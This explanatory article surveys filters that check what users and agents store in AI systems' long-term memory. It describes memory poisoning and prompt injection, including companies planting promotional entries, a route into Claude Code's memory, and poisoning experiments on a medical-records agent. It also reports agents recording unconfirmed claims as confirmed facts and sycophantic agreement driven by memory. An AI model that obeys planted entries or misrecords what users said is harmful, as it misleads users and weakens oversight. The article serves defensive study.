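# Safety filters that check what users teach an AI system before it is stored in memory

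## What does it mean to teach an AI system, and why check what it is taught?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training, which sets the values of billions of internal numbers called weights. The developer normally leaves the weights alone after training, and conversations do not change them. Many assistants still carry information from one conversation to the next, such as the user's job, a preferred report style or a correction to an earlier mistake. They keep it in memory, a store of entries outside the weights. The software copies text from memory into the model's input when the text looks relevant. Taught knowledge means the facts, rules, preferences and corrections that a user gives a system for later use. TeachMe, a question-answering system from 2022, is an early example of a system that kept its users' corrections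 in memory.

Memory matters most in agents because they act on what they retrieve from it. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or email. Nothing guarantees that a stored entry is true or safe to act on.

### Store, write and retrieve

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats memory as the part that lets a model keep adapting when its weights are slow to change. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reduces memory to three components, $M = (S, W, R)$. The store $S$ persists between sessions. The write function $W$ takes the current context (the conversation and any documents or tool results in it) and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function $R$ takes a query and returns some of the entries.

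Suppose an office manager, while chatting with an assistant about something else, mentions that the office closes at 5 p.m. on Fridays. The write function saves the remark in memory as a short, dated entry. Three weeks later, the manager opens a new chat and asks the assistant to book a courier for Friday afternoon. The retrieval function looks for entries close in meaning to the request and returns the closing time, although the request never mentioned it. The software adds that entry to the model's input, and the assistant books the courier for 3 p.m., before the office closes.

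*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the last step as a formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid [s_t; c_t; h_t])$$

The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, produces its next action $a_t$ from the standing instructions $s_t$, the retrieved entries $c_t$ and the recent conversation $h_t$, joined into one input. The lesson does not change $\theta$. Everything the system has "learned" about Fridays is in $c_t$, so deleting the entry removes the lesson.

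Systems differ in when they retrieve memories. Dash and colleagues report that the open-source agent OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool, while another, Hermes, loads its persistent memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session. A bad entry in Hermes therefore reaches the model even when the user's question is unrelated to it.

Entries also differ in kind. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the closing time. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds steps that an agent follows when a task fits them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles returns for a shop and keeps a record of each one. After hundreds of returns, the agent may derive a general rule about which damaged items qualify for express replacement,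 and a stored script may then set out the steps for processing a return. An error in the script affects every return the agent handles, rather than just the one case a single record describes. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it governs execution directly.

### Writes the user orders and writes the model infers

The simplest way to teach an assistant is to tell it to remember something. Dash and colleagues call this a direct write, in which an explicit instruction determines what is stored. In an inferred write, the model's own reasoning determines the content. For example, the developer may give the model a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. The system may also save a summary of a conversation that has just ended or exceeded the model's input limit. Or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure.

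Consumer products save both what users ask them to remember and what they select on their own. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a user can tell Claude to "remember this", and Claude also saves topics unprompted during the chat. (An older version, still available on some business plans, rebuilds a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours.) In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, and Claude uses the new date in the next conversation without having been told to save it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT also saves memories both on request and unprompted, and separately draws on past chats.

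When an AI system infers what to store from a conversation, it can change the meaning of what was said. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave ten hedged remarks to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and both rewrote all ten as confident facts. A control store that kept the original wording changed none of them. Kwon's scenarios were artificial, but Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same drift across sixteen models in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave a user's claim more authority than the user had, and in 25.0% it dropped any sign of where the claim came from.

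Agents sometimes store information that no user taught them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged. Agents had recorded between 86% and 100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. A filter that inspects only what users type would miss this sort of error, because it arises when the agent writes to memory.

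### Why a stored error lasts

A false statement in a single prompt can spoil one conversation, but one stored in memory comes back whenever retrieval selects it, by which time the user may have forgotten saying it. Mao and colleagues measured the difference with 1,600 tasks. In each, a user made a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. They then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a fresh session, so that only the agent's own notes could carry the claim across. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% where it had not. The second figure is above zero because a model can arrive at the same bad view on its own. The rates were lower for the newest models, at 40.8% and 16.8%, but failures were still more than twice as common when the claim had been saved.

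The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because agents chose which claims to save and may have saved the ones they already found convincing. But the gap was still 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task, so differences between claims cannot explain most of it. Even when the later questions were in a different domain from the claim, answers relied on it in 43.4% of runs with a saved note, compared with 17.8% of runs without one.

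Retracting a claim is harder than teaching it. When Mao and colleagues had the user retract the claim in conversation, one model running in Hermes still failed 33.6% of same-domain questions, down from 36.3%. Asking the agent to edit the stored note lowered the failure rate to 30.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that a saved entry can remain after the original chat is deleted. Persistence also has a benefit, since correcting an entry once fixes every later conversation that uses it.

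A statement that was true when it was stored can also become false later. In another of Kwon's tests, a colleague had held administrator rights but lost them in a session that the memory product never processed. Both products kept the old status as an unqualified fact. An agent deciding on access requests then granted every request that exceeded the colleague's actual rights.

Deliberate attacks exploit the same persistence. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction, such as a command hidden in a web page that an agent has to summarise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that this works because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Memory poisoning means getting a harmful or false entry stored so that it affects later behaviour. Dash and colleagues point out that an injected prompt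 has to be present each time it takes effect, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write to memory. The two overlap because an injected instruction can cause that write. But a poisoned entry can also be a plausible false fact with no instruction in it, which a detector of suspicious commands would miss.

This already happens outside laboratories. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real companies that tried to promote themselves by planting favourable entries in the memory of people's assistants. How well the prompts worked varied by assistant and over time. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a more serious case in which Cisco researchers showed that content from an ordinary software project could reach the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and shape its behaviour across projects and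 reboots. Anthropic closed that route after Cisco reported it.

### Unsafe and false

A filter for taught knowledge looks for statements that are false or unsafe, and a statement can be one without being the other. A statement is false if it does not match the world. It is unsafe if acting on it, or on what a system infers from it, can do harm.

A user might teach the system that "the office closes at 5 on Fridays". This is harmless, but no outside source, such as an encyclopaedia, covers it, so only people who know the office can check it. If the office actually closes at 4, the entry is false, and a courier who relies on it could arrive to find the door locked.

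The claim "Paracetamol is safe at any dose" is false and dangerous. Healthdirect, Australia's public health information service, gives a limit of 4 grams a day for adults and warns that taking too much can cause fatal liver damage. The claim is harmful because it says "any dose". According to the NHS, one extra dose is unlikely to cause problems. A sentence about the recommended dose would be useful advice, so a filter cannot simply block everything about paracetamol.

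The lesson "Mixing two cleaning products gives a stronger cleaner" is hard to judge because it sounds like a household tip and is true of some pairs. Washing-up liquid and cleaning vinegar together will remove grease and limescale, but bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner give off toxic gas. The user who taught the lesson may have been right about the pair they used, but it becomes dangerous when the system applies it to another pair. This is unsafe generalisation, in which a lesson that was harmless where someone learned it does harm in another case.

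Accuracy is no guarantee of safety either. A correct door code is a hazard in an email to the wrong person.

### Where a check can act

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory entry into six phases, from writing to deletion, and sorts defences by phase. The main opportunities to apply these defences to a taught statement are when the system stores it, when the system retrieves it and just before the system acts.

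A write-time filter checks a candidate entry before it enters the store. It can admit the entry, reject it, or quarantine it, which means holding it back from use until someone confirms or rejects it. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs classifiers that strip suspected injections from content before a write, and it compares explicit memory writes with what the user intended. Claude refuses to save certain subjects, such as government ID numbers, even on request, but that filter checks an entry's topic rather than its truth. Many agents have no write-time filter, and Dash and colleagues list its absence among the weaknesses that make poisoning possible. A filter would probably reject the paracetamol statement, since a medical reference contradicts it. It is much less likely to catch the cleaning rule, because nobody has yet asked about bleach when the rule is written.

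A read-time check examines a stored entry when the system retrieves it, so it can take into account the question being asked and the entry's age. Lin and colleagues give the example of a former policy, which is relevant to a historical audit but wrong as current guidance. The Friday closing time might pass this check after three weeks but need confirmation after two years. Provenance, a record of who or what the entry came from, helps with this check.

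The last chance to catch a harmful entry comes just before the system acts on it. In a reasoning audit, a person or a model checks the reasoning chain, which is the series of premises and steps that leads the system to an answer or action. Suppose a user has bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner in the cupboard and asks for something stronger for the bathroom. The chain would run from the stored rule, through the two bottles, to the advice to mix them. The entry looks no worse than it did when it was stored, but the audit can now inspect the step from "two products" to "these two products". Auditing at this stage delays the action, and it has to work for every action that relies on the entry.

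### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can fail by letting a bad entry through or by blocking a good one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two errors. The true positive rate is the share of bad entries that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of good entries that it blocks.

Suppose a filter checks 100 candidate entries, 10 bad and 90 good, and blocks 7 of the bad ones and 5 of the good ones. Its true positive rate is 7/10, or 70%, and its false positive rate is 5/90, or about 5.6%. The filter has let three bad entries into memory and kept five good ones out. Blocking everything would raise both rates to 100%.

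On MPBench, a set of poisoning attempts and benign examples that Dash and colleagues built, the best-balanced of four off-the-shelf injection filters caught about 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign inputs. Neither rate accounts for how common bad entries are, and they are presumably rare in ordinary use. If 10 of 1,000 entries are bad, a filter with those rates will block about seven bad entries and ten good ones.

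## How does a filter decide that a taught statement is unsafe?

A write-time filter usually runs a series of checks, starting with the fastest so that the slower ones have fewer entries to process. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes an open-source memory system that applies fixed rules, then trained classifiers, and can then have a language model review the entry. The paper's tests confirm that the software runs as designed, but do not measure how many bad entries it stops.

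AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* gives similar advice to customers who build agents on Amazon's cloud service. It recommends checking an entry's format, then its meaning, then whether it fits the current task. The advice covers every route into memory, because tool results, messages from other agents and automatic summaries can all carry a bad entry. AWS suggests checking meaning before a conversation is stored and again before the system merges records into long-term memory. The final wording needs a check too, since Kwon found that memory products can save a hedged remark as a definite fact.

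### From format to meaning

The first stage checks only the format of an entry, so it cannot detect false statements. The software compares the entry with a template that specifies the required fields, the type of value in each and the permitted length of the text. This catches an entry with no source, or one with a paragraph in the date field.

A strict length limit can keep out some planted instructions, which tend to be long, but it doesn't work reliably. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested a limit of 80 characters per entry on an email assistant, against automated attacks that adapted to the defence. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a plain list of memories, 85% of attacks succeeded with or without the limit. With mem0 the rate fell from 80% to 20%, but the limit was the weakest of the four defences they tested. Cutting text can also make a good entry dangerous.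 "Paracetamol is safe for adults to take for headaches, colds, fever and back pain, up to 4 grams a day" is reasonable advice, but its first 80 characters leave out the maximum dose.

The second stage, pattern matching, searches the text for fixed words and formats, such as a phrase from a known attack or a card number. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked an entry. AWS warns that keyword filters miss instructions that an attacker has encoded or spelled with look-alike characters. These filters can also misjudge legitimate instructions, because people who want an assistant to remember something use the same words as people who want to poison its memory. For example, "from now on" is a warning sign in a stranger's email, but a user might also write it when asking for British spelling.

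A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be an attack or to break a rule. It judges a text by its overall resemblance to those examples, so it can catch an attack that avoids the listed words. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses classifiers of this kind to detect injections, though Microsoft's account gives no detection rates. For developers who build their own agents, Microsoft says its classifier scans documents, tool responses and the emails that trigger an agent. These classifiers learn to recognise commands, so their training does not cover dangerous claims that contain none.

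A model judge is a language model that reads the candidate entry alongside a written policy and decides whether the entry complies. It can take meaning into account, but what it catches depends on the question in the policy. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, uses a model to judge whether users have plainly stated something lasting about themselves or asked the assistant to remember it. The entry goes into the user's profile only if the model's answer passes a threshold of 0.8. "Keep forty as my usual limit" is stored there, while "only sixty dollars tonight" is kept only for that evening's shopping. This prevents temporary conditions from becoming permanent rules, but it doesn't test whether an entry could hurt anyone.

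Microsoft's guidance to developers suggests a policy for sensitive subjects in which an agent never infers a user's health, race, religion or politics, and stores such details only if the user states them explicitly. Under a policy on harm, the filter would instead have to check whether a person could get hurt by acting on the entry.

### Adding the signals up

One check on its own is often inconclusive, so many designs combine several into a trust score. In its simplest form, the score starts at 1 and loses points for each failed check:

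$$t = 1 - \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad \text{store the entry if } t > \tau$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the entry fails check $i$ and 0 if it passes, $p_i$ is the penalty for failing, and $\tau$ is the threshold. An entry that fails two checks with penalties of 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Raising the threshold blocks more entries, both good and bad.

A version published by the security company Forcepoint adds up risk points instead. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan gives an entry 30 points for a phrase that asks the system to remember something, 30 for a contact or supplier the organisation has never dealt with, 40 for contradicting an existing memory and 20 for touching a sensitive category such as payment details. The source's reputation also counts, but it has no fixed number of points. In the worked example, a web page presents an unfamiliar firm as the official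 provider for emergency travel bookings, and the entry scores 70 out of 100.

This is Forcepoint's own proof of concept, with no measured detection rates. The sample code uses simpler rules than the article describes. It adds 25 points to an entry's score for each of four kinds of suspicious wording, and another 25 if the user has not confirmed the entry. The agent refuses to rely on any entry that scores 50 or more. The code also runs this check when the agent retrieves an entry, after the entry has been stored.

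### Trust scores in a medical-records agent

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, built two filters based on trust scores for an agent that answers clinicians' questions about patients. The agent writes database code to find each answer, then saves the question, the background knowledge it used and the code in a memory that all staff share. For each new question, it uses the most similar saved entries as worked examples. Any ordinary user can try to plant an entry that links one patient's number to another patient's records, and the agent could then answer a later question with the wrong person's history.

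The first design, input/output moderation, checks both the request and the result. It first scans the request for keywords and suspicious control characters, and calls a language model if the scan is inconclusive. It blocks high-risk requests. Otherwise the agent carries out the request, and the filter inspects the resulting code for dangerous operations such as network access or starting other programs. It can also use a model to judge whether the code is relevant to the question, and can rerun the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Each failed check subtracts a fixed penalty from the trust score, and only results that score above a threshold go into memory. A log records the score and the reasons for each decision. Sunil and colleagues report no separate results for this design.

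The second design, memory sanitisation, adds another layer behind the first. A guard model gives each candidate entry an initial score between 0 and 1, based on whether the code is safe and relevant and the answer is correct. The filter then adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the dataset's answer key, rerunning the code if the operator has enabled this, and searching for dangerous code and known poisoning phrases. When the agent later retrieves examples, the filter lowers the trust scores of older entries, drops entries that fall below a threshold or match a known pattern, and ranks the rest by both trust and similarity to the question. The answer key makes this problem easier than the real one, because a hospital that needs the agent would not already have a list of correct answers.

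Sunil and colleagues tested memory sanitisation with 101 poisoning attempts on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. They ran the test once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini-2.0-Flash, each time using the same model as both agent and guard.

The filter was far too strict with GPT-4o-mini, rejecting all 23 candidate entries, including the benign ones. Their scores averaged 0.28 and never rose above 0.4. With Gemini-2.0-Flash it was far too loose. It stored 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were poisoned. A simulated retrieval check with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the poisoned entries.

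Sunil and colleagues conclude that filters like this need careful calibration of the threshold, but calibration would probably not have fixed the Gemini run. No entry scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have produced the same decisions, and the 54 poisoned entries had the same score as the 28 good ones that were also stored. The problem was the score, which, as they acknowledge, reflected the model's confidence. They propose checking claims about patient numbers against a database that users cannot alter, which would give the filter evidence from outside the model. Both models are weak by current standards, so these rates are poor evidence of how a newer judge would perform.

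Rejecting every entry, as the filter did in the over-strict run, also keeps memory empty, which is when a single missed malicious entry does the most damage. In a separate experiment without the filter, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini when memory was empty, but in under 7% when memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. The rate fell because the system retrieved the legitimate entries instead of the malicious one.

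### What to do with a doubtful entry

Most designs can do more than store or reject an entry. AWS recommends blocking and logging clearly harmful entries and quarantining ambiguous ones, along with their time, source and session, for a person to review. Forcepoint's options for a high-risk entry are to reject it, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it or mark it as untrusted. Microsoft 365 Copilot removes the suspicious part of the content and records memory updates in the customer's audit log so that security staff can trace them.

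Each option suits a different kind of doubt. Asking the user works well when the entry came from a web page or the model's own inference, because the user can say that they never taught it. It does little about honest mistakes, since someone who believes that paracetamol is safe at any dose will confirm it. Quarantine needs a reviewer who knows the subject. For example, a security analyst in another city would not know when the office closes on Fridays. Rewriting can keep the useful part of an entry, but it may change the meaning.

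The right threshold also depends on what the agent is for. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* notes that losing a mention of a drug allergy is unacceptable for a medical agent but tolerable for a casual chatbot. This is a reason to make a medical filter lenient, but the risk of storing a false claim about doses is a reason to make it strict. No single threshold would suit both kinds of entry, so the filter would need to treat allergies and dosing advice differently.

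### Storing facts but never instructions

A blunter policy is to store only facts and reject instructions, because facts inform the model without telling it what to do. The memory company Zep gives similar advice about how an agent should use its memory. Zep's *Memory security best practices* tells developers to treat memory as evidence for a decision, never as an instruction or permission to act. It also warns that labels around retrieved text do not make it safe, since the model can still follow a command inside them. Keeping the command out of memory avoids that risk.

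However, a facts-only filter would drop many instructions that users find useful, such as "always respond formally", which Microsoft gives as an example of an instruction that assistants store. One of Microsoft's chat projects stores both instructions and facts. It applies instructions to every reply unless the current prompt overrides them, and uses facts only when they are relevant. Microsoft (2026) also offers stored procedures on its developer platform to help agents follow proven workflows.

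In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested 71 scenarios in which an agent received a correction while working on one company, such as an instruction to put "USD" next to amounts, and then had to apply it to a different company. With no memory, the agent scored 10% for compliance. Two memory products built for facts, mem0 and Zep, raised the score only to 12% and 15%. The agent scored 55% when it retrieved pieces of the old conversation, and 95% with a system that turned corrections into explicit rules.

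The gap is probably smaller in practice. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built both the winning system and the benchmark, and they say that mem0 and Zep might do better with other settings. The systems also retrieved entries differently, so the wording of the rules cannot explain the whole gap. The researchers also found that adding a one-sentence reason to each rule did not improve compliance and sometimes lowered it, because the model would evaluate the reason and occasionally not follow the rule. Rules without reasons work best when the user is right, but this matters for safety because the model presumably follows wrong rules just as readily.

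A facts-only policy also protects less than it seems to, because a factual statement can influence what the system does without containing an instruction. In Forcepoint's example, the claim about the official travel provider is phrased as a fact but would still send a stranded traveller to the wrong firm.

Another shortcut is to store only what the user types. In Das and colleagues' tests, this cut the attack success rate to 10% or less wherever they could apply it. But the assistant could no longer remember its own suggestions, and in one configuration its success rate on tasks that depended on them fell from 95% to 25%.

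*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stores outside claims but keeps the agent from acting on them until they pass a check. By default, a writing convention that the researchers placed in an agent's memory turned up in 14 of 30 later tasks, although no user had asked for it. ZoneClaw instead puts outside claims, together with their source, in a low-trust zone that the parts of the agent that plan and act cannot read. A separate gatekeeper can promote a claim only if the claim agrees with memory that an attacker cannot write to directly. In 480 trials, successful attacks fell from 372 to 6, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458.

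ZoneClaw puts facts from the user straight into the trusted zone because Ma and colleagues assume the user is honest. That assumption is fair when the threat is a stranger's email, but an honest user can still be wrong.

### Three statements from an honest user

None of the sample statements about the office, paracetamol and cleaning products comes from an attacker, but much of the pipeline is designed to detect attacks. The outcomes in this table follow from how the stages work and are not test results.

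| Stage | "The office closes at 5 on Fridays" | "Paracetamol is safe at any dose" | "Mixing two cleaning products gives a stronger cleaner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pattern matching | Passes | Passes, unless the list covers medicines | Passes, as it names no chemical |
| Injection classifier | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Forcepoint's risk points | 0, or 40 if memory holds a different time | 0 | 0 |
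| Model judge with a harm policy | Passes | Fails | Probably passes |
| Facts-only rule | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the user starts with "remember this", Forcepoint's score goes up by 30 for all three statements. The harmless statement can get the highest risk score, because an older closing time in memory adds 40 points while a potentially fatal overdose adds none. Forcepoint designed the score to catch planted suppliers and payment details, and its examples of sensitive categories do not include health. A company could add health to the list, but correct advice about doses would then get the same 20 points as the false claim.

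Only the model judge has a good chance of stopping the paracetamol claim. A model with ordinary medical knowledge can recognise the danger from the claim itself, without knowing who will ask or why.

The cleaning rule is much harder for the judge to identify as unsafe, because it is true of washing-up liquid and cleaning vinegar and mentions neither bleach nor ammonia. If the policy requires the judge to decide whether the statement is harmful, the judge could reasonably answer "no". *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in filters for deliberate attacks, which cannot observe, when an entry is written, harm that depends on a later situation.

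A stricter policy could reject any statement that might hurt someone if acted on in any situation. A capable judge might then identify the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia. But it would also have to reject most other practical tips, including "a hotter pan browns meat faster", because a hotter pan could lead to an oil fire.

The filter would do better to ask the user which two products they mixed and store the answer. "Washing-up liquid and cleaning vinegar together remove limescale" is just as useful in the user's bathroom, and gives the system no reason to include bleach. But the filter will ask only if it can detect that "two cleaning products" is broader than what the user tried.

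## How does a filter decide that a taught statement is false?

A filter cannot check a taught statement against the world directly, but it can compare the statement with the entries already in memory, the model's own knowledge, outside sources or the result of acting on the statement. Each of these comparisons can also make a true statement look false. Corrections are especially at risk, because people often teach an assistant something after it has made a mistake.

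### Comparing a statement with what is already known

To compare a statement with memory, the filter retrieves the entries closest in meaning and uses a model to judge whether the statement and those entries can all be true. If memory holds "the office closes at 4 on Fridays", a new entry that gives 5 o'clock conflicts with it. At least one of the two must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If memory holds no closing time, the check finds no conflict. The paracetamol claim also passes unless someone has stored a dose limit, and the cleaning rule would pass against almost any set of stored entries.

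The filter can also ask a model whether the statement is true. This works for the paracetamol claim but not for the office's closing time, which no model learned in training. Zahn and Chana measured how much a model's own knowledge protects it from false statements in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave a Claude model a memory with eight false statements for every true one and no filter. It correctly answered 72.6% of questions about well-known subjects from Wikipedia, 45.2% about research papers published after its training, and 32.0% about invented drug measurements. Asking the model repeatedly and checking that its answers agree, as in *ConsistencyGate* (2026), keeps some invented facts out of memory, but a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

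An outside source can settle the paracetamol claim. A search on the cleaning rule would find both mixtures that work and warnings about bleach, so the verdict depends on whether the filter looks for a supporting example or an exception. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) recommends checking outside sources for facts that change, and asking the user what they meant or how widely their statement applies. The office's closing time falls between the two, because it is a fact about the world that the filter can check only with people at the office.

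Several sources may amount to one piece of evidence if they copied each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested this in invented scenarios with teams of six agents that shared a memory. Rules that required two sources, and counted near-identical texts as one, admitted 12% to 31% of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% of true ones. A rule that required an authoritative source and no contradiction did better, admitting 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. But that rule relied on the source's label. When the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as coming from an official register, the share of later answers that repeated it rose from zero to 70%.

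Even when Li and colleagues gave the two-source rule an exact record of which sources were copies, it admitted 95% of the false claims that had independent support, compared with 90% of the true ones.

### Trying the lesson on a task

An agent can also test a lesson by acting on it. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory filter based on this idea (A-MemGuard is a different system). It checks lessons that an agent draws from its own work, not statements from users. After each task, a model judge reads the record of the agent's actions and scores four things from 1 to 5: whether the agent completed the task, whether the record supports the result, whether the agent's actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The judge sees only what the agent could see, such as error messages and public test results.

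In its simplest form, the overall score is an average, with each score $v_j$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{v_j - 1}{4}$$

A lesson becomes active only if $R$ is at least 0.70 and the judge's confidence is at least 0.60. In one example, an agent filtered a table of users, edited the first row and saw a confirmation message, but never checked that the row belonged to the right person. The judge's scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2 gave an $R$ of about 0.44, so MemGuard stored a provisional warning to check the row's identity first instead of the lesson "edit the first row". In borderline cases, the judge reviews the record twice more, once for supporting evidence and once for risks.

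MemGuard keeps the scores with the entry and uses them again when it retrieves, merges or archives entries. It treats two entries as conflicting if they cover a similar situation but recommend different actions or received different verdicts. It chooses between them based on their verdicts, scores, confidence, age and past use, rather than automatically choosing the newer one.

Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models on command-line work, programming and two sets of web tasks. MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of model and task set. It beat ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system in the tests, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points on command-line work and programming and by 3.5 to 7.9 points on the web tasks.

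The benefit of keeping the scores, rather than discarding them after filtering once, varied by model. On the web benchmark WebArena, Qwen-3.5-Plus scored 50.5% with ReasoningBank, 52.0% with a one-time filter and 58.4% with MemGuard. The figures for Gemini-3.1-Pro were 63.1%, 67.8% and 69.1%, so the one-time filter accounted for most of that model's gain.

The judge also made mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the benchmarks' results and found that it had counted 9.3% of failed tasks as successes. In a separate hand check of 800 verdicts, they found 60 that wrongly accepted a lesson. MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of those lessons out of active use. Of the remaining 22, 12 influenced a later action and 6 were linked to a failed task.

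A trial would work for the office hours, though it could waste a courier trip. Nobody should test the paracetamol claim, and every normal dose that did no harm would seem to confirm it. The cleaning rule would pass a trial with washing-up liquid and vinegar, but that trial would not show whether the rule is safe for bleach.

Experience can also teach an agent something false. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that had written in its notes that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent built taller towers. A false note like this can persist because an agent that follows it stops placing blocks and so gathers no evidence against it.

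### When an honest user is wrong

Sincere mistakes are a particular problem because models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which is called sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when a stored belief causes the agreement. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Recalling Too Well* by simulating conversations in which a user held a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. They passed each conversation through a commercial memory product, asked the model a related multiple-choice question, and recorded how often a model that had answered correctly without memory switched to the user's wrong answer.

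With GPT-5.2, this happened on 2.6% to 3.7% of the science and medical questions, depending on the memory product, a small increase from 1.1% when the model read the whole conversation instead. On moral questions, the rate was 18.1% to 41.2%, compared with 5.7% for the whole conversation. Most people agree on the answers to these moral questions, but they are a weaker guide to how a filter would handle facts.

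These errors occur partly because the products leave out some of the conversation. Mem0 mostly stores the user's side, so the assistant's objections can be lost. On moral questions, its error rate was 43.7% when the simulated assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had argued against it. Zep also keeps some of what the assistant said, and its error rate was 24.8% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 15.7% when it had argued against it. When Bensal and colleagues made Mem0 record both sides, its rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3%, although it often attributed both views to the user. Replacing Mem0's entries with summaries of the conversation reduced the rate to 12.8%.

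A filter that reads only the finished entry misses useful evidence. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the question and the stored text, which correct answers the model would abandon. Most scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A larger classifier might do better, but the stored text would still omit the assistant's objection.

A retraction by the user had a much larger effect. When the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's error rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Retractions helped far less in Mao and colleagues' tests, probably because the agent had already saved the claim.

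Memory also helped when the user was right. Storing correct beliefs in Mem0 or MemOS corrected about 87% of the wrong answers to moral questions. Across the three memory products, it corrected 38% to 43% of the wrong science and medical answers. A filter that rejected every belief the model disagreed with would have prevented many of the errors, but it would also have prevented these corrections.

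### Why corrections look like errors

A correction is useful because it contradicts something the system has stored. Suppose the system has stored 5 as the office's closing time on Fridays, and the manager tells it that the office now closes at 4. A filter that rejects contradictions will keep the old time, however often the manager repeats the new one. The system will also become harder to correct as its memory fills up, since each stored entry is one more that a new statement can contradict.

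An early program, TEIRESIAS, pointed out how a new rule differed from existing ones and let the teacher decide what to do. Davis described it in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1977). It helped experts add rules to systems such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infections. TEIRESIAS built summaries of the existing rules on each subject and compared each new rule with them. If similar rules usually included a condition that the new one lacked, it reported the omission and offered to add the condition, which the expert could refuse.

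This kind of comparison checks for an unusual gap rather than a contradiction, so it might catch the cleaning rule. If the other cleaning tips in memory all name their products, one that mentions only "two cleaning products" stands out, and the filter has a reason to query it.

### Belief revision and a protected core

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same problem as belief revision, the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out the dominant version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that includes everything the sentences logically imply. Revising $K$ by a new sentence $p$ takes two steps:

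$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The first step, $K \div \neg p$, removes enough beliefs that $K$ no longer implies that $p$ is false. The second step adds $p$ and whatever now follows from it. The theory's Success rule requires $p \in K * p$, so the revised set always contains the new information. A memory that followed this rule would accept every correction, but it would also accept false claims, such as that paracetamol is safe at any dose.

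In 1997 Makinson proposed screened revision, which drops the Success rule. It protects a core of beliefs $A$ and checks new information against the part of the core that the agent holds, $A \cap K$:

$$K \circ p = \begin{cases} K *_A p & \text{if } p \text{ is consistent with } A \cap K \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $*_A$ means a revision that leaves the protected beliefs in place. If $p$ contradicts the core, nothing changes.

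Suppose an assistant holds three beliefs:

- Taking far too much paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage (protected).
- The office closes at 5 on Fridays.
- The courier collects an hour before the office closes.

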